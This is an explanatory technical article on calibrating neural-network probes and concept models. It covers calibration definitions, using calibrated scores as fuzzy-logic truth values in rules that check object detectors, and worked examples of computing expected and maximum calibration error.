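# Calibrating probes and concept models: training loss, Laplace approximation and expected calibration error

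## Probes, concept models and what calibration means

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, which are the numbers each layer computes. From those numbers alone, it predicts some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a photograph shows a wheel. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as a probability. For example, if a truth probe gives a statement 0.8, they assume the statement has an 80% chance of being true. A probe is calibrated if its scores can be read this way, so that 80% of the statements it scores 0.8 are true. A poorly calibrated probe can still separate true statements from false ones almost without error.

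Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what a network's layers do. They observed that classes become easier to separate linearly with depth. When the property is a named concept, such as "arm", computer vision researchers call the probe a concept model. It may give one score for a whole image or one for every pixel.

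### How a probe works

The network stays frozen: training a probe changes none of the network's weights. A researcher runs a set of labelled inputs through it and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each input then has a vector x, often several thousand numbers long, and a label y, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, together with a learned offset b:

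z = w·x + b

This number z is the logit, and it can take any value. The sigmoid function squeezes it into a score:

s = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. Training fits w and b to the labels, usually by minimising the log loss, which is −log s for a positive case and −log(1 − s) for a negative one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains its probes this way on the activations at the last token of a sentence (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), with an added penalty on large weights.

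To train a truth probe, Marks and Tegmark (2023, *The Geometry of Truth*) generated statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." They wrote one true and one false statement for each city, such as the false "The city of Baghdad is in China." They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a probe could not succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. They then ran the statements through LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the closing punctuation mark, where they had found information about the whole sentence in intervention experiments.

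The vision case uses the same arithmetic. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) attached concept models for ankle, arm, eye, leg and wrist to two trained object detectors. A layer of such a network outputs a grid over the image, with a list of numbers, one per channel, at each position. Each concept model is a 1×1 convolution, which is a linear probe that multiplies the list at every position by the same w and adds the same b. With 256 channels, the arm model would have 257 numbers to learn, and a sigmoid would turn its logits into a map of arm scores, which can be enlarged to the size of the image. Schwalbe et al. wanted to use these scores as fuzzy truth values, degrees of truth that a logical rule can combine, which led them to calibration.

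### Two definitions of calibration

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, explain calibration with a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain at 0.7. One day's weather cannot confirm or refute the figure. Over all the days with a forecast of 0.7, however, it should have rained on about 70% of them, and the same should hold for the other forecasts. For a probe this becomes

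P(y = 1 | s) = s

for every score s that the probe gives out. The left side is the frequency of positive cases among those with score s. The expected calibration error puts the typical distance between the two sides into one number.

The second definition comes from networks that choose among many classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, look only at the class that the network picks and at its confidence c in that class, and require that

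P(prediction correct | c) = c

This is top-label calibration, which is what authors mean when they compare confidence with a "rate of correctness". Schwalbe and colleagues describe calibration as a match between confidence and the probability that the prediction is correct. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) applies a similar test to question answering with the language model GPT-J, checking, for example, whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The probes were better calibrated than the model's own answers, but the comparison favours them because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any.

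A yes/no concept has only one score, s, so the confidence c must be computed from it. If the probe predicts "yes" when s is at least 0.5, then c is the larger of s and 1 − s. For example, a background pixel with an arm score of 0.03 gets the prediction "no arm" with confidence 0.97. Comparing the raw score of 0.03 with a correctness rate of 97% would show a very large error even if the probe were perfectly calibrated. This mistake would affect nearly all the data, because most pixels in most photographs show no arm.

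Even when one computes the confidence properly, the two definitions can disagree, because scores of 0.8 and 0.2 both amount to a confidence of 0.8. Take a probe that gives out only these two scores:

| Score | Cases | Positive cases | Prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 700 | yes | 700 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | no | 900 |

Of the 2,000 predictions, 1,600 (80%) are correct, so top-label calibration is perfect. But only 70% of the cases scored 0.8 are positive, and only 10% of those scored 0.2. The probe's scores are too high in both groups, which makes its "yes" predictions overconfident and its "no" predictions underconfident. The pooled figure hides both errors. If P(y = 1 | s) = s for every score, the predictions are always right as often as their confidence implies, so the first definition guarantees top-label calibration as well. Someone who wants to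 read s as the probability that an arm is there therefore needs the first definition.

The same cancellation occurs with many classes. Gupta and Ramdas tested an image classifier on ten classes and looked at its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. The average confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was nearly the same, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. They propose requiring calibration separately for each predicted class.

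They call this stricter requirement "top-label calibration" and the version of Guo and colleagues "confidence calibration", but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses "top-label" for the looser version, as the definition above does. For yes/no concepts, the predicted class and the confidence together determine the score s, so the stricter requirement is the same as P(y = 1 | s) = s.

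### Calibration and ranking

The most common measure of probe quality is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores. For example, cubing every score of a well-calibrated probe turns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.729, 0.216 and 0.125. The AUROC stays the same, but the probe is no longer calibrated, because cases that now score 0.125 are still positive half the time.

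A probe can just as easily be calibrated without ranking pixels well. If 10% of pixels show an arm, a probe that outputs 0.1 for every pixel satisfies both definitions of calibration. But its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, so it can't help find arms. A report on a probe therefore has to include measures of both calibration and ranking.

A sigmoid at the end of a probe does not guarantee calibration either. Marks and Tegmark also built a probe that needs no optimisation, in which w is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, and the score is sigmoid(w·x). If the activations at this layer were all twice as large, w would double along with x and every logit would quadruple, so a logit of 1 (score 0.73) would become 4 (score 0.98). The ranking of the statements would not change. The construction does not tie the size of a logit to how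 often statements with that logit are true. This did no harm in their experiments, because they needed only the direction of w and the classifications it gives.

Correlation does not measure calibration either. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how often a language model answers a given question correctly over 50 attempts. The probe's output correlated with the observed accuracy at r = 0.80, and they conclude that the model encodes "well-calibrated" information about its accuracy. The correlation is good evidence that the activations carry information about the model's accuracy, but r would still be 0.80 if every output were half as large.

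### What a score is calibrated about

The probability in P(y = 1 | s) is a frequency in some population. A probe calibrated on one population may be badly miscalibrated on another, most simply because the base rate, the share of positive cases, differs. Half of the city statements in Marks and Tegmark are true. If a probe calibrated on them were applied to a collection where 95% of statements are true, one would expect the statements it scores 0.5 to be true far more than half the time.

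Other distribution shifts harm probes more. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, then tested whether they could tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well on Spanish–English word pairs, where the probability the language model assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative, as it is for many negated statements. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) lists such shifts, along with label errors, among the main causes of uncertainty in a network's predictions.

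What a calibrated score means depends on how the labels were made. Schwalbe and colleagues derived their body-part masks from keypoints, which mark joints and facial features as single points. A calibrated arm score of 0.8 therefore means that 80% of pixels with that score fall inside an area constructed from those points. This area is close to the visible arm but may differ from it at the edge of a sleeve. For some of their test data, Marks and Tegmark used claims that people had labelled true, false or neither, and kept only those unanimously labelled true or unanimously labelled false. "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" was kept as true. A probe calibrated on such labels is calibrated to what labellers agree on. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that even with their simplest statements they cannot distinguish truth from common belief, because the two coincide throughout the data.

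The choice of event matters most for probes on language models, where several events are called "truth" or "correctness". A probe may predict whether a statement in the input is true, or whether the model's own answer is correct. The probes in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) predict which answer the model will eventually choose, right or wrong.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, also distinguish the probability that a model answers a question correctly from the probability that a particular answer is correct. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the ideal score for the first probability is 0.6, while the ideal score for the second is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it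 is wrong.

The choice between these events matters in practice. Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether at least one of 64 sampled answers to a mathematics problem would be correct. For Qwen3-8B, a predictor given the true correctness of one sampled answer had a mean squared error of 0.154, while an imperfect probe trained on the model's average accuracy per question had an error of 0.013.

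A probe's score is also easy to mistake for the language model's own degree of belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) train probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, using statements about invented places such as "Norminsk" for the third class. Although they speak of beliefs, they say that calibration only justifies reading the probes' outputs as probabilities of those three labels, and does not show that the language model holds credences equal to them.

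### Held-out data

A probe's scores on its own training examples are a poor guide to its calibration. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, but a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B has a weight for each of the 5,120 entries in an activation vector. With more weights than examples, the probe can fit almost any labelling, even a random one, and training then pushes its scores towards 0 and 1 regardless of the frequencies on new data. Researchers therefore need to check calibration on held-out data, which was not used to fit the probe.

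If the check shows a mismatch, the usual fix is to learn a correction that maps scores to frequencies, which also requires labels. The correction can overfit too, so it has to be tested on separate examples. The labeled data is therefore split into a training set for fitting w and b, a calibration set for fitting the correction, and a test set used only for measurement.

Dies and colleagues used about 55%, 20% and 25% of their statements for training, calibration and testing. They considered that the raw scores of their probes "cannot be directly interpreted as probabilities", so they fitted a small logistic regression on the calibration set to convert the scores to class probabilities. They also used this set to choose which layer of the language model to probe, so a calibration error measured on it would be too low, and only the test set can give a fair figure. *Testing the Limits of Truth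 Directions in LLMs* (2026), a study of how far truth probes generalise, uses a 70/30 split, which is enough for measuring accuracy but leaves no separate data for fitting a correction.

How one divides the data matters as much as the proportions. Dies and colleagues kept entities exclusive, so that a city in the training set appears in neither of the other two sets. Otherwise a probe could do well on a test statement about Surat because its training data had included Surat. For pixel-wise concept models, all the pixels of an image should stay in the same set, since neighbouring pixels of one arm are nearly copies of each other. Schwalbe and colleagues used COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs. They split its training images four to one for training and validation, and evaluated on its separate validation images.

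## Using confidence scores as truth values in logical rules

Schwalbe and colleagues built their concept models to check object detectors against rules such as "Heads and limbs belong to a person". If a detector's inner layers show an arm but it outputs no person there, it has probably missed someone. To run this check, a program has to combine several scores between 0 and 1 into one number for the whole rule, and errors in the scores carry over into that number.

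### How to evaluate a rule on scores

For a pixel p, the rule has the form

IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

The left side means "eye or arm or wrist or leg or ankle" and takes the five concept models' scores at p as inputs. The right side holds if some pixel close to p belongs to a person. The person scores come from the detector's final output, and each pixel inside a predicted box gets that box's score. Schwalbe and colleagues used the simplest version for most of their experiments. In this version, only p itself counts as close to p, so the right side is the person score at p.

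If all scores were 0 or 1, ordinary truth tables would do, and the rule would fail only where there is a body part and no person. Rounding every score at 0.5 would produce such inputs, but it would also turn 0.51 and 0.99 into the same value. Fuzzy logic instead replaces the truth tables with functions that accept any number from 0 to 1. Its usual AND functions, called t-norms, ignore the order and grouping of their inputs, never fall when an input rises, and return x for "x and 1". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, mathematicians can assemble every continuous t-norm from just three, which belong to Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product logic. Schwalbe and colleagues define the connectives as follows:

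| | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a and b | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) | a·b |
| a or b | min(1, a + b) | max(a, b) | a + b − a·b |
| (not a) or b | min(1, 1 − a + b) | max(1 − a, b) | 1 − a + a·b |

The last row is the strong implication, which reads "if a then b" as "not a, or b".

In textbook Gödel and product logic, "not a" is 1 if a is 0, and 0 for every other value. An arm score of 0.001 would then give "no arm" a truth value of 0, just as a score of 0.999 would. The negation 1 − a is an addition to these two logics, and it suits classifiers better because their scores are almost never exactly 0.

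Logicians tend to prefer the residuated implication, which is the largest z for which "a and z" does not exceed b. In product logic this is b/a whenever b is smaller than a. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2002) describes the strong implication as "logically less interesting" than the residuated one. Take a background pixel with an arm score a of 0.02 and a person score b of 0.01. The strong implication in product logic gives 0.98, so the rule is nearly true, as it should be for background. The residuated implication gives 0.5 in product logic and 0.01 in Gödel logic. An error of one percentage point in the arm score is enough to cause these low values, so the residuated implication needs very accurate calibration near 0. Schwalbe and colleagues found that it raised many false alarms at low scores, even after they had set all concept scores below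 0.005 to 0, and chose the strong implication.

### What miscalibrated scores do to the result

Suppose that a pixel has an arm score of 0.9 and a person score of 0.2, but the arm model is overconfident, and only 60% of pixels with that score show an arm. Using 0.6 in place of 0.9 changes the truth of the rule considerably:

| Logic | With arm score 0.9 | With true frequency 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 | 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 |
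| Łukasiewicz | 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.30 | 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Gödel | max(0.1, 0.2) = 0.20 | max(0.4, 0.2) = 0.40 |

The effect of calibration depends on the choice of logic. With the raw score, an alarm set to ring when the rule's truth value falls below 0.5 rings in all three logics. With the corrected score, it rings only in Gödel logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, the error of 0.3 in the arm score changes the result by the full 0.3. Product logic multiplies the error by one minus the person score, which reduces it to 0.24. Gödel logic uses only the larger of the values for "no arm" and "person", so an error affects the result only if it changes that larger value.

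Errors also accumulate when a rule joins many concepts with OR. Take a background pixel where each of the five body-part models gives 0.1, although only 2% of pixels with that score show the part in question. The value of IsBodyPart is then far too high:

| Logic | Five scores of 0.1 | Five scores of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.10 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 0.1 |
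| Gödel | 0.1 | 0.02 |

If the detector gives this pixel a person score of 0, the rule has a truth of 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic. That is the threshold for an alarm, even though every body-part model gave its part a low score. The truth is 0.59 in product logic and 0.9 in Gödel logic. With the corrected scores, all three logics give about 0.9 or more.

The problem gets much worse when a program checks whether a rule fails anywhere in an image, because this check is an OR over all pixels. If each of the 160,000 pixels in a 400 by 400 image shows a violation of 0.001, the OR is 1 in Łukasiewicz logic and indistinguishable from 1 in product logic, but still 0.001 in Gödel logic, which takes the maximum. Schwalbe and colleagues used the Gödel version for this step because it gives the smallest values. Since one noisy pixel can determine the maximum, their image-level monitor first averages the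 violations over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the height of a head in their test images.

### Whether miscalibration breaks the order

Schwalbe and colleagues give a more basic argument for calibration. They write that fuzzy logic assumes that "the truth meaning monotonously increases with the truth value", and that bad calibration violates this assumption. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because badly calibrated scores can still rank cases correctly. For example, if the arm model is overconfident and only a fraction s² of the cases it scores s contain an arm, a higher score still means that an arm is more likely.

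The order is wrong only if the frequency falls somewhere as the score rises, for example if 50% of pixels scored 0.6 show an arm but only 40% of those scored 0.8 do. This could happen if an arm model gave its highest scores to the limbs of puppets. Schwalbe and colleagues found that one of their detectors, Mask R-CNN, seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets, but they did not attribute this to a falling calibration curve.

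An order-preserving distortion causes errors when a rule compares different concepts. Suppose the overconfident arm model gives a pixel 0.6 (true frequency 0.36), and a well-calibrated eye model gives it 0.5. The Gödel OR returns the arm score because it is larger, although an eye is more likely. The Gödel AND returns the eye score because it is smaller, although an arm is less likely.

If both models had the same distortion, Gödel's AND and OR would still pick the right concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gödel logic as a logic of comparative truth, because whether a formula holds depends only on the order of the values. Adding the negation 1 − a means the right concept is no longer guaranteed. With an arm score of 0.7 and a person score of 0.4, the strong implication is max(0.3, 0.4), so the person score determines the result. If the true frequencies are the squares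 of these scores, the implication becomes max(0.51, 0.16), and the arm score determines the result.

Distortion also changes what a fixed threshold means. For the arm model above, a threshold of 0.5 lets through pixels with only a 25% chance of showing an arm. One can repair this without calibrating anything, by moving the threshold to 0.71. But this only works for a single concept. When a rule combines several scores, distorting one of them can change which pixels look most suspicious. In product logic, the strength of a violation is the arm score times one minus the person score. Consider two pixels, and suppose that arm scores of 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.55:

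| | Arm score | Person score | Violation, raw | Violation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Pixel B | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Correcting the scores makes B a worse violation than A, reversing the order given by the raw scores. Any threshold on the raw violations that flags B also flags A.

Schwalbe and colleagues' argument is therefore right when comparing truth values across concepts, as logical rules routinely do. But calibration doesn't determine where to set the threshold. In their experiments, the best alarm threshold was far from 0.5 both with and without calibration.

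### Degrees of truth and probabilities

A more fundamental objection is that a probability is not a degree of truth, so a calibrated score would be the wrong input for fuzzy logic. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) insist on this difference in *Fuzzy logic and probability*. Fuzzy logic deals with vague statements such as "Petr is young", which may be only partly true even when Petr's exact age is known. Probability measures how strongly one should believe a statement that is either true or false. "This pixel lies inside the arm mask" is either true or false, so a score of 0.6 expresses uncertainty about the mask and does not mean that the pixel is 60% arm.

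Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, the truth of "a and b" depends only on the truth of a and the truth of b. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, point out that the probability that the sun shines at noon tomorrow and it rains at midnight does not follow from the two separate probabilities. In one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5, but "heads and tails" has probability 0 and "heads and heads" has probability 0.5. No formula can give both results, because a function that receives only 0.5 and 0.5 has to return the same answer each time.

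The body-part rule mixes the two kinds of number. In one version, Schwalbe and colleagues make closeness decrease with distance, so that two pixels at a distance of four are "close by" to degree 0.8. The distance is certain, and no set of labels could show whether 0.8 is the right frequency. Calibration therefore applies to the arm and person scores in the formula, but not to the closeness.

Hájek and colleagues also offer a way to use probabilities in fuzzy logic. They keep the statement "there is an arm", which is true or false, and add "an arm is probable", which is vague and can be true to a degree. They define that degree as the probability of an arm. A calibrated score of 0.6 is then a legitimate truth value, but the rule now concerns what is probable. Fuzzy AND gives the truth value of "an arm is probable and an eye is probable". "An arm and an eye together are probable" is a different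 statement, and its truth value requires the probability of the combination as a separate input.

The logic of Hájek and colleagues has an axiom for OR that includes the probability of "a and b". For example, if a and b each have probability 0.5 and occur together with probability 0.1, the axiom gives "a or b is probable" a truth value of 0.9, which is the probability of "a or b" (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1). They prove that truth values satisfy all their axioms exactly when they form a consistent set of probabilities.

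Concept models trained separately may produce scores that are inconsistent as probabilities. Schwalbe and colleagues drew their arm masks from the shoulder, elbow and wrist, so almost every wrist pixel is also an arm pixel. A wrist score of 0.7 and an arm score of 0.5 are then inconsistent, but nothing in the training prevents them. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic*, explore two ways to avoid this. One is to use a logic in which contradictions do not have this effect, and the other is to weaken the premises according to how inconsistent they are.

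The Łukasiewicz implication can also be interpreted in terms of frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a betting game by Robin Giles in which each basic statement comes with an experiment that may succeed or fail, and each player pays the other $1 for every statement they assert whose experiment fails. A player who asserts "if arm, then person" has to assert "person" if the opponent asserts "arm". With success rates of 0.9 for "arm" and 0.2 for "person", the player expects to pay $0.80 and receive $0.10, a net loss of $0.70. The truth of the implication is one minus this loss, or 0.30, as in the table above. If the arm experiment actually succeeds only 60% of the time, the loss is $0.40 and the truth is 0.60. Calibration therefore matters, because the expected losses are correct only if the scores match the success rates. Even then, the game gives an average payment,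 not the probability that the rule holds.

### Dependence between concepts

How far can that probability differ from the result of the fuzzy connectives? Suppose that two concepts both have a calibrated score of 0.5. If they are "sitting" and "standing" for the same person, they never occur together. If they are two names for the same thing, they occur together half the time. Every value between 0 and 0.5 is possible too, including the 0.25 of independent concepts. In general, for concepts with probabilities a and b,

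max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(a and b) ≤ min(a, b)

The lower limit is the Łukasiewicz AND and the upper limit is the Gödel AND. The product AND is correct if the concepts are independent. For OR, the lower limit is Gödel's max(a, b) and the upper limit is Łukasiewicz's min(1, a + b).

The same limits explain why the three logics disagreed about the alarm. With probabilities of 0.6 for an arm and 0.2 for a person, the probability of "no arm, or a person" can lie anywhere from 0.40, the Gödel result, to 0.60, the Łukasiewicz result. Product logic gives 0.52 because it assumes independence. Better calibration of the two scores would not narrow this range, because the scores don't determine how often an arm and a person occur together. The range is much smaller when the scores are close to 0 or 1. For example, concepts with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 must occur together between 85% and 90% of the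 time.

A single rule can contain several kinds of dependence. In the data of Schwalbe and colleagues, the wrist lies inside the arm and the ankle inside the leg, while eyes, arms and legs seldom overlap. If each of the five parts has a probability of 0.02 at some pixel, the wrist and ankle add nothing to the arm and leg, so the probability of any body part is about 0.06. Gödel logic gives 0.02 and the other two logics give 0.10. Training a single concept model on the label "any body part" would avoid the problem, and its calibration could be checked like that of any other probe. But every new combination would then need its own model, whereas connectives can join existing models freely.

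Since the arm masks come from annotated people, practically every arm pixel belongs to a person, and the rule is true almost everywhere. Among pixels with an arm score of 0.6 and a person score of 0.2, arms cannot be more common than persons, so at least one of the scores must be wrong for this group, even if both models are calibrated over all pixels. A rule truth of 0.52 therefore measures how well the two outputs fit together, not the probability that the rule holds. This is why Schwalbe and colleagues speak of "logical consistency". Finding out how often an inconsistency of a given size means a missed person requires counting such cases in labelled images.

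### Models that learn their own rules

In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the image's class from those concept scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues) adds a layer of fuzzy logic between the two steps. The layer pairs concepts at random and applies 16 logical operations to each pair, such as AND, implication and exclusive OR (one or the other but not both). Training sets the weight of each operation and how the results count towards each class. Accuracy rose from 75.2% for the standard model to 81.1% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and from 55.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR100, another image collection. On artificial images whose classes follow known logical rules, the model found the correct rules.

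These results are evidence that logical combinations of concepts help with classification, but only weak evidence about whether the scores are calibrated. If a concept's scores are all too high, training can compensate by changing the weights in the last layer. A hand-written rule with a fixed threshold has no such correction.

Even with calibrated scores, the learned operations ignore dependence between concepts. Vemuri and colleagues motivate exclusive OR with the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown, and compute it as a + b − 2ab. If a photograph is too dark to tell the colour, both concepts might score 0.5. The formula then gives 0.5, but the correct value is 1 if the fur is certain to be exactly one of the two colours. In general, when two concepts each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that exactly one is present could be anything from 0 to 1.

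A concept score in these models may also carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. When a network learns concepts and classes together, it can raise the "grey legs" score for a certain species because this helps the final classifier identify the species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a model's class predictions can be well calibrated even though its concepts are unreliable. To test for leakage, they train several models separately and connect the concept detector of one to the final classifier of another. If the "grey legs" score tracks grey legs in both models, the swap should not make the predictions worse.

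The first experiment used simple drawings of coloured shapes and varied the training weight of the concept labels relative to the class labels. At full weight, the exchanged models classified every image correctly. At a hundredth of that weight, the original models were still 99.6% accurate, but accuracy after an exchange fell to 20.5%, and the detected concepts matched their labels only 51.6% of the time, which is about chance level. At a tenth of full weight, training each detector with five classifiers at once raised accuracy after an exchange from 26% to 49%. This reduced the leakage but did not come close to eliminating it.

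On the bird photographs, with full weight on the concept labels, the exchange lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, and the concepts matched their labels 95.7% of the time. But this comparison rounds each score to yes or no, so it would not reveal it if scores of 0.9 were right only 60% of the time.

Scores for individual photographs could still be badly wrong. For one picture of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five separately trained detectors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the classifier labelled the bird a shiny cowbird. All five detectors could be calibrated over the whole collection and still disagree like this, because calibration only constrains averages over many cases. In a logical rule, the truth value of "grey legs" for this bird would then range from 0.02 to 0.99, depending on which detector supplied the score.

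## Computing the expected calibration error

A probe's scores are nearly continuous, so a test set rarely contains enough cases with a score of exactly 0.83 to show how often such cases are positive. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore groups cases with similar scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of positive cases there.

### The procedure

For a yes/no probe, the computation has five steps:

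1. Run the finished probe on held-out examples and record the score and the label of each.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and sort the cases into them by score.
3. In each bin, compute the mean score and the observed frequency, which is the number of positive cases divided by the number of cases.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two (the gap) and multiply it by the bin's share of all cases.
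5. Add up the results.

With N cases in total, and nₘ cases, mean score sₘ and observed frequency oₘ in bin m, the formula is

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |oₘ − sₘ|

The sum runs over all bins, and empty bins add nothing. The maximum calibration error (MCE) ignores the bin sizes and takes the largest gap:

MCE = max |oₘ − sₘ|

The comparison should use the mean score of a bin, not its midpoint. If the pixels scored between 0 and 0.1 have a mean score of 0.01, and 1% of them show an arm, the gap is 0. Using the midpoint of 0.05 would give a gap of 0.04.

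The lowest bin also has to include 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* defines bins that contain their upper limit but not their lower one, so a score of exactly 0 belongs to no bin. This caused no problem in that paper because the confidence in a predicted class is never 0, but a background pixel's score can easily round to 0.

### An example with 100 cases

Suppose that a probe scores 100 held-out cases, 25 of them positive, and that four bins of width 0.25 give these values:

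| Mean score | Cases | Positive cases | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.095. The MCE is 0.20, which is the gap in the bin at 0.70. That bin has only ten cases, and one more positive case there would have halved its gap and lowered the MCE to 0.15, the next largest gap.

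A nearly empty bin can make the MCE very large. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, a correction method reduced a network's ECE from 4.6% to 0.54% but raised its MCE from 34% to 73%. The bin with the 73% gap held at most about 75 of the 10,000 test images, since a larger bin would have pushed the ECE above 0.54% on its own. Guo and colleagues consider the MCE less suitable for small test sets.

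In the example, the observed frequency is below the mean score in all four bins, so the probe's scores are too high. The ECE doesn't show this because it discards the sign of each gap. As *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out, a single ECE value can hide a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the direction of each bin's error. It plots each bin as a point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the probe is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A point's vertical distance from the diagonal is that bin's gap. The ECE is the weighted average of these distances, and the MCE is the largest.

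Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, as in all four bins of the example, and points above it mean they are too low. If a probe's scores are too extreme, the points lie above the diagonal on the left, where the low scores are too low, and below it on the right, where the high scores are too high.

Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents. In the example, the point at 0.05 stands for 50 cases and the point at 0.70 for 10, but they would look equally important. A histogram of the scores next to the diagram shows these counts.

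### The top-label version

The ECE was originally meant for yes/no classifiers. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced it, along with the MCE, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) and computed both with ten bins. Later authors usually cite the same team's 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. In one of its experiments on simulated data, a support vector machine had an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99% on 1,000 test cases, but an ECE of 0.14.

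In 2017, Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to top-label calibration, so that it compares confidence with the share of correct predictions. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes this as turning the task into a yes/no problem in which a case is positive if the prediction is correct.

Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues found that image and text classifiers of the time typically had ECEs of 4% to 10%. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while an older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9% but made far more errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that other researchers later confirmed some of these findings. These figures are for whole networks from 2017, so we can't use them to predict a probe's ECE.

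Probes can have much higher calibration error. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes that separate correct from incorrect medical statements. Across 16 combinations of language model and writing style, the raw scores had an average ECE of 0.341, even though the probes ranked the statements well.

In the 100-case example, scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both amount to a confidence of 0.95, and scores of 0.30 and 0.70 to a confidence of 0.70, so each pair shares a bin:

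| Confidence | Cases | Correct "no" | Correct "yes" | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 | 49 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 65/70 = 0.929 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 22/30 = 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

The top-label ECE is 0.025, about a quarter of the binary ECE of 0.095, for the same probe and the same cases. It is lower because it pools "yes" and "no" predictions made with the same confidence, so their errors partly cancel. At a confidence of 0.95, a calibrated probe would get 47.5 of the 50 "no" predictions and 19 of the 20 "yes" predictions right, but this probe gets 49 and 16 right. The "no" predictions are underconfident by 1.5 cases and the "yes" predictions overconfident by 3, so the pooled bin contributes an error of only 1.5 cases out of 100. At a confidence of 0.70, there are 3 more correct "no" predictions than expected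 and 2 fewer correct "yes" predictions, so the pooled bin contributes an error of 1 case.

Gupta and Ramdas propose binning the "yes" and "no" predictions separately, which prevents this and gives 0.095 again. Comparing raw scores with the share of correct predictions would give a meaningless 0.625.

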